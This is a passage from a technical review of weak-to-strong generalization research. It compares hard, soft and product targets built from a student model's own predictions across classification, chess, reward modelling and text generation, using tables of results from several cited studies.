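Tests on open models mostly cover much smaller gaps. EleutherAI estimated that pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, its student had 256 times as much compute as its supervisor, a gap of about 2.4 orders of magnitude. Anthropic reports that Wen and colleagues used Qwen 1.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen 3-4B in their open-model experiments, which is a 64-fold gap by the same rule. The rule is crude, because developers now train small models on far more data than it implies, but neither pair comes close to the widest gap in the GPT-4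 family.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers the clearest comparison of two gaps because it keeps Qwen-14B as the student and changes only the supervisor. The table restates its results as differences in accuracy, in percentage points. "Room" is the difference between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels. "Lead" is how much a student trained only on weak labels outperformed its supervisor. The last two columns show how much each type of target made from the student's own predictions added to accuracy, compared with training only on weak labels.

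| Supervisor and task | Room | Lead | Hard target | Product target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, SciQ | 28.7 | 13.2 | +4.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 25.0 | 1.0 | −3.7 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 22.6 | 4.8 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 9.6 | 4.3 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 11.0 | 1.9 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 10.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | +1.6 |

On average, the hard target did not help more when the capability gap was larger. It added 0.7 points with GPT-2 as the supervisor, where the gap was larger, and 1.0 with Qwen-1.8B. The student's lead over its supervisor seems to matter more than the room for improvement. With GPT-2 labels, SciQ and BoolQ left similar room for improvement, but the plain student finished 13 points above its supervisor on SciQ and only 1 point above it on BoolQ. The hard target helped most on SciQ and did harm on BoolQ, as the disagreement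 calculation would predict. On BoolQ, the student evidently had the ability to do better but was not applying it to the task, so its own answers were poor targets.

On average, the hard target scored 0.6 points above the product target with the larger gap and 0.5 points below it with the smaller one. This fits the expectation that a softer target does relatively better when the gap is smaller, but most of the change comes from two of the six settings and could easily be noise.

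*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used the confidence loss with 12 pairs of open models, in which supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled data for students of 7 to 9 billion. Across 15 language tasks, the students' average accuracy was 75.1% before training, and the fine-tuned supervisors' was 79.2%. Hard targets made from the students' initial predictions would have been 4.1 points less accurate than the weak labels, which is why the warm-up matters. The students reached 82.5% after training, overtaking their supervisors, but the results include no students trained without the confidence loss for comparison.

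Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, even after the analysis controlled for the difference in accuracy (a partial correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gain). The same study compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If supervisors and students both follow this trend, they will disagree less often, and the student's own predictions will have less to correct, whether they are used as hard or soft targets.

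A strong student's answers can also override the supervisor's when only the supervisor is right. The weak-to-strong students were right on only 42.2% of the examples that the supervisor got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong. A hard target might make this loss worse by reinforcing the student's wrong answers, though the experiments did not test that.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a different method for training chat models worked better when supervisor and student were closer in size, for example when a student with 7 billion parameters had a supervisor of the same size instead of one with 1.5 billion. A bigger gap usually means worse labels, and it helps only a method that can use what the student already knows.

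Some of the most promising conditions for an own target remain untested. In *Trust Functions*, OLMo 2 13B answered 73.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly before any training, while its supervisor, OLMo 2 1B, answered 43.1% correctly. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 7.4 for true labels. The student's own answers were more accurate than its labels from the start, so early errors should have been much less dangerous, but the experiments included neither a hard nor a soft own target.

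## What happens on harder tasks, with many classes or free text?

Difficulty can mean three things for a student that learns partly from its own predictions. An example may lie near the student's decision boundary, where its prediction is close to 0.5, and there is a good case for using a confidence cut-off or a softer target. The student may also represent a whole task poorly, so that even its confident predictions are often wrong. Improving those predictions probably matters more than the form of the target. Or the task may have a huge number of possible answers, as it does when a model writes text. Nobody seems to have directly compared hard and soft targets made from the student's own predictions for text.

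### Examples near the decision boundary

Rounding the student's predictions to hard targets discards the most information near 0.5. If the student is well calibrated, the hard target is wrong for 45% of the examples to which the student assigns a probability of 0.55, but for only 1% of those at 0.99. Tasks whose classes lie close together have more examples near 0.5, which is one reason Das and colleagues needed well-separated classes for their largest gains.

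With a confidence cut-off, training uses the student's own target only where the student gives one answer a probability above, for example, 0.8. Elsewhere the student learns from the weak label alone. A moderately sharpened target has a similar but more gradual effect, because it barely moves predictions that are near 0.5. Both methods rely on the supervisor where the student is unsure, so they help only if the supervisor is more accurate than the student on those examples.

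A developer could also drop uncertain examples altogether, but this has a poor record. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI dropped the 10% of examples where classifiers fitted to the student's activations disagreed most with the weak labels, and on many datasets the students did worse than with ordinary training.

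Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show why filtering labels by the supervisor's confidence can harm the student in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* Their supervisors were small chat models that wrote ten solutions to each mathematics problem. They measured confidence as the share of solutions that reached the most common answer. Raising the required share made the remaining labels more accurate, but it also tended to remove difficult problems. On a scale from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the filter became stricter, students improved at first, then got worse.

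To recover the discarded problems, Shi and colleagues had the student answer them after a first round of training. They kept its most common answer to a problem if enough of its solutions agreed, then trained a fresh copy of the student on both sets. This is equivalent to using a hard target with a blend weight of 1 and a confidence cut-off on the recovered problems. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for Llama 3 70B supervised by Llama 3 8B Instruct.

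| Agreement required of the supervisor | After first round | Confident own answers added | All own answers added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 79.0 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 80.7 | 79.6 |

Adding the student's confident answers helped in every row, while adding all its answers never helped and usually hurt. The differences between the last two columns, 0.9 to 2.7 points, are not large for a test of 1,319 questions, and Shi and colleagues seem to have reported the best of several cut-offs. Still, this is the most direct evidence that rounding the student's hesitant predictions is a mistake.

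The cut-off can also be too strict. In a test of DeepSeek models on 5,000 competition problems, a student scored 16.8% when trained only on problems where at least half of the supervisor's solutions agreed. Adding the student's own answers raised the score to 20.5% with a 40% cut-off, but only to 18.4% with a 60% cut-off. The best cut-off varied between tasks, and Shi and colleagues had no automatic way to choose it.

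Discarding difficult examples can limit what a model learns even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on correctly labeled chess puzzles that human players find easy. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Tasks the student represents poorly

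On chess puzzles, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered almost none of the performance gap when the supervisor was very small, but could recover over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, the share of the gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Burns and colleagues therefore trained a chain of models, with two intermediate sizes between supervisor and student. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the next model, and so on up to the student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

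EleutherAI mentions chess as a task where the confidence loss is ineffective and attributes this to Burns and colleagues, whose paper reports no test of the loss on chess. Whether the loss would work there is an open question.

The student's own predictions might help in chess. Some large students trained with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, so a large model's moves before fine-tuning were probably better than the weak labels too. If so, the student already represented chess well enough, and training on weak labels hid its ability. Saving its moves before fine-tuning, as either hard or soft targets, would have preserved that ability.

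A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. On this task, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and Burns and colleagues wrote when announcing their results that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". They gave no figures and did not mention a soft alternative, so this is evidence against the hard target on that dataset but not evidence for a soft one. Yao and colleagues saw a small improvement from a hard target on public chat comparisons, so the failure may not extend to all preference data.

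In the conference version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison between two replies. They therefore first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, both good and bad, without the human ratings. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. Stopping at the best step, as judged by true labels, brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have helped the student a little.

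This extra training changes what the student knows before it makes any prediction, while rounding or sharpening only changes how strongly training reinforces the prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

A student's activations can also contain information that its predictions miss. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the student's activations. The classifier scored 72% on the original pretrained student and 78% on a student already fine-tuned on weak labels, which was noticeably higher than that fine-tuned student's own accuracy. Full fine-tuning on true labels scored 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, but a target built from the student's predictions would have missed some of that information.

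### When there are many classes

Burns and colleagues say that class balancing is practical only with a few classes. With 1,000 equally common classes and a batch of 32, each class appears 0.03 times on average, so a batch can't match the class proportions. The usual alternative to the threshold is to take the student's most likely class. This requires no information from the rest of the batch, but it doesn't protect against favouring one class too often.

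The condition for a disagreement to survive also changes. Suppose the student favours class A and the supervisor favours class B, and the student can fit the example separately. The student keeps its answer if the blended target gives A more than B:

w(B) − w(A) < α / (1 − α)

where w(A) and w(B) are the supervisor's probabilities for the two classes. At α = 0.2, the right side is 0.25. A yes-or-no supervisor that gives its answer 70% exceeds this limit, because the difference is 0.4. But with many classes, a supervisor may give its favourite only 20%, and then the student's answer always survives. The same small blend weight can therefore protect far more disagreements when there are many classes, including mistaken ones.

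Rounding also discards the student's ranking of the other classes. This can matter when the two models rank different classes first but both give the same second class a high probability. The table shows an invented example with a blend weight of ½. The soft average uses a saved prediction from the student so that the student's term doesn't cancel out.

| Answer | Supervisor | Student | Hard target, blended | Soft average | Product |
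| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Both soft methods choose B, which neither model ranked first. If the models' evidence is independent and well calibrated, B is the best answer, but the hard target reduces its probability to 0.20. In a yes-or-no task, the soft methods can't choose an answer that neither model ranked first, so results from such tasks may understate the value of soft targets elsewhere.

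### What a hard target means for text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from many thousands. A soft target for text gives a probability to every possible token at every position. A hard target is a single written answer, which the student can produce greedily, by taking the most likely token each time, or by sampling tokens according to their probabilities.

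A greedy target always reinforces the student's most likely answer, whereas a sampled target matches the student's probabilities on average. If a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, a sampled "yes" pushes it up by 0.3 and a sampled "no" pushes it down by 0.7. Since "yes" is sampled 70% of the time, the pushes cancel on average. A soft target with a stop-gradient has the same average effect without the sampling noise.

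Using the most common of several sampled answers as the target falls between using a single sample and always using the student's most likely answer. Suppose a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a yes-or-no question. With ten samples and ties broken at random, the target will be "yes" about 90% of the time. On average, this is equivalent to sharpening with k of about 2.6. The majority answers in Shi and colleagues' method are therefore closer to a sharpened target than to a plain sample, even before the cut-off removes the less confident ones.

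The noise from sampling hard labels can substantially increase a model's error. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear yes-or-no classifier whose true probabilities depend on only s of d features. If there are more examples than features, training on the true probabilities as soft labels recovers the right model exactly. With hard labels sampled from those probabilities, any method that treats all directions in the data alike, including ordinary gradient descent, keeps an excess error of at least the order of (d − 1)/n, where n is the number of examples. A method suited to sparse problems can reduce this to the order of s · ln(d)/n. For 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 examples, these quantities are about 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constant factors.

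This result supports saving a student's probabilities instead of one sampled answer per question. But the theory uses the true probabilities as soft labels, and a student's predictions are not the true probabilities. The result also does not cover hard labels made by taking the most likely class.

A written answer can also contain information that a yes-or-no label lacks. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues' student scored slightly higher than its supervisor (75.2% versus 74.8%) when it trained on the supervisor's worked solutions, but lower (13.6% versus 14.6%) when the labels contained only final answers. These labels came from the weak supervisor, but the same would probably apply to answers the student wrote itself.

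### Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the student's hard target on classification and text generation. The classification task was SciQ, with Qwen-7B as the student. The generation task was slot filling, in which Llama-2-7B had to extract details from a spoken command, such as the time in a request for a reminder. Five models with around a billion parameters each supervised the students, separately and together. The table gives average PGR over three runs.

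| Supervision | SciQ, no own target | SciQ, hard | Text, no own target | Text, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-Large | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| TinyLlama | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| All five, losses combined | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| All five, Bayesian | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

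The hard target helped in every row on SciQ. On the text task, it lowered PGR with four of the five single supervisors, but the results varied widely between runs. The underlying score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.681 across those five supervisors without the hard target and 0.680 with it. The fall from 0.61 to 0.33 with combined losses is clearer evidence of harm. The text task also had a smaller performance gap and a different student, so free text may not be the cause of the harm.

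In the Bayesian version, the student predicts an amount of evidence for each answer, and its probabilities are the shares of the total. Equal evidence of 2 and 2 or of 20 and 20 gives the same probabilities but expresses different degrees of certainty. The main part of the loss is

ln(total evidence) − ln(evidence for the labelled answer)

which is ordinary cross-entropy applied to those shares. What distinguishes the method is an extra penalty that reduces the evidence for answers the label contradicts. The student's own target is still its likeliest class, so the method changes the loss around the hard target without softening it. On text, adding that target raised the score from 0.718 to 0.721, with a standard deviation of 0.013 between runs. The Bayesian loss seems to have prevented the harm seen with combined losses, but the experiment doesn't show that the hard target helped.

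Softening the supervisors' labels made a much larger difference than softening the student's own predictions. With all five supervisors and the Bayesian loss, PGR was −0.15 when each token in the supervisors' answers was treated as certain, 0.45 when each token had an estimated probability, and 0.67 when the other possible tokens had probabilities too.

Cui and colleagues keep the supervisor's probability for its token and divide the rest among the other tokens in proportion to the student's probabilities. Suppose the supervisor gives its token 0.7, while the student gives that token 0.4 and two alternatives 0.45 and 0.15. The remaining 0.3 is then split into 0.225 and 0.075. The student's contribution is soft, but it doesn't preserve the student's preference, because the target for its top token is only 0.225. If training treats the target as fixed, the student's part cancels out, and the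 loss only moves the probability of the supervisor's token toward 0.7. The gain probably came from keeping the student from becoming too certain of the supervisor's tokens.

Estimating these labels takes extra work because the two models may split words into different tokens. Cui and colleagues multiply the supervisor's token probabilities to get a probability for each whole word. They then divide that probability among the student's tokens, giving higher probabilities to the tokens where the student is more confident.

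A product target for text would need a similar conversion before it could multiply the models' probabilities. Burns and colleagues suggested the product for generative tasks because it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, but this is also true of a target made from the most likely token. The better argument for the product is that it can favour a token to which both models give a reasonable probability, as it did with answer B. However, it also counts the weak label repeatedly, which would affect every token.
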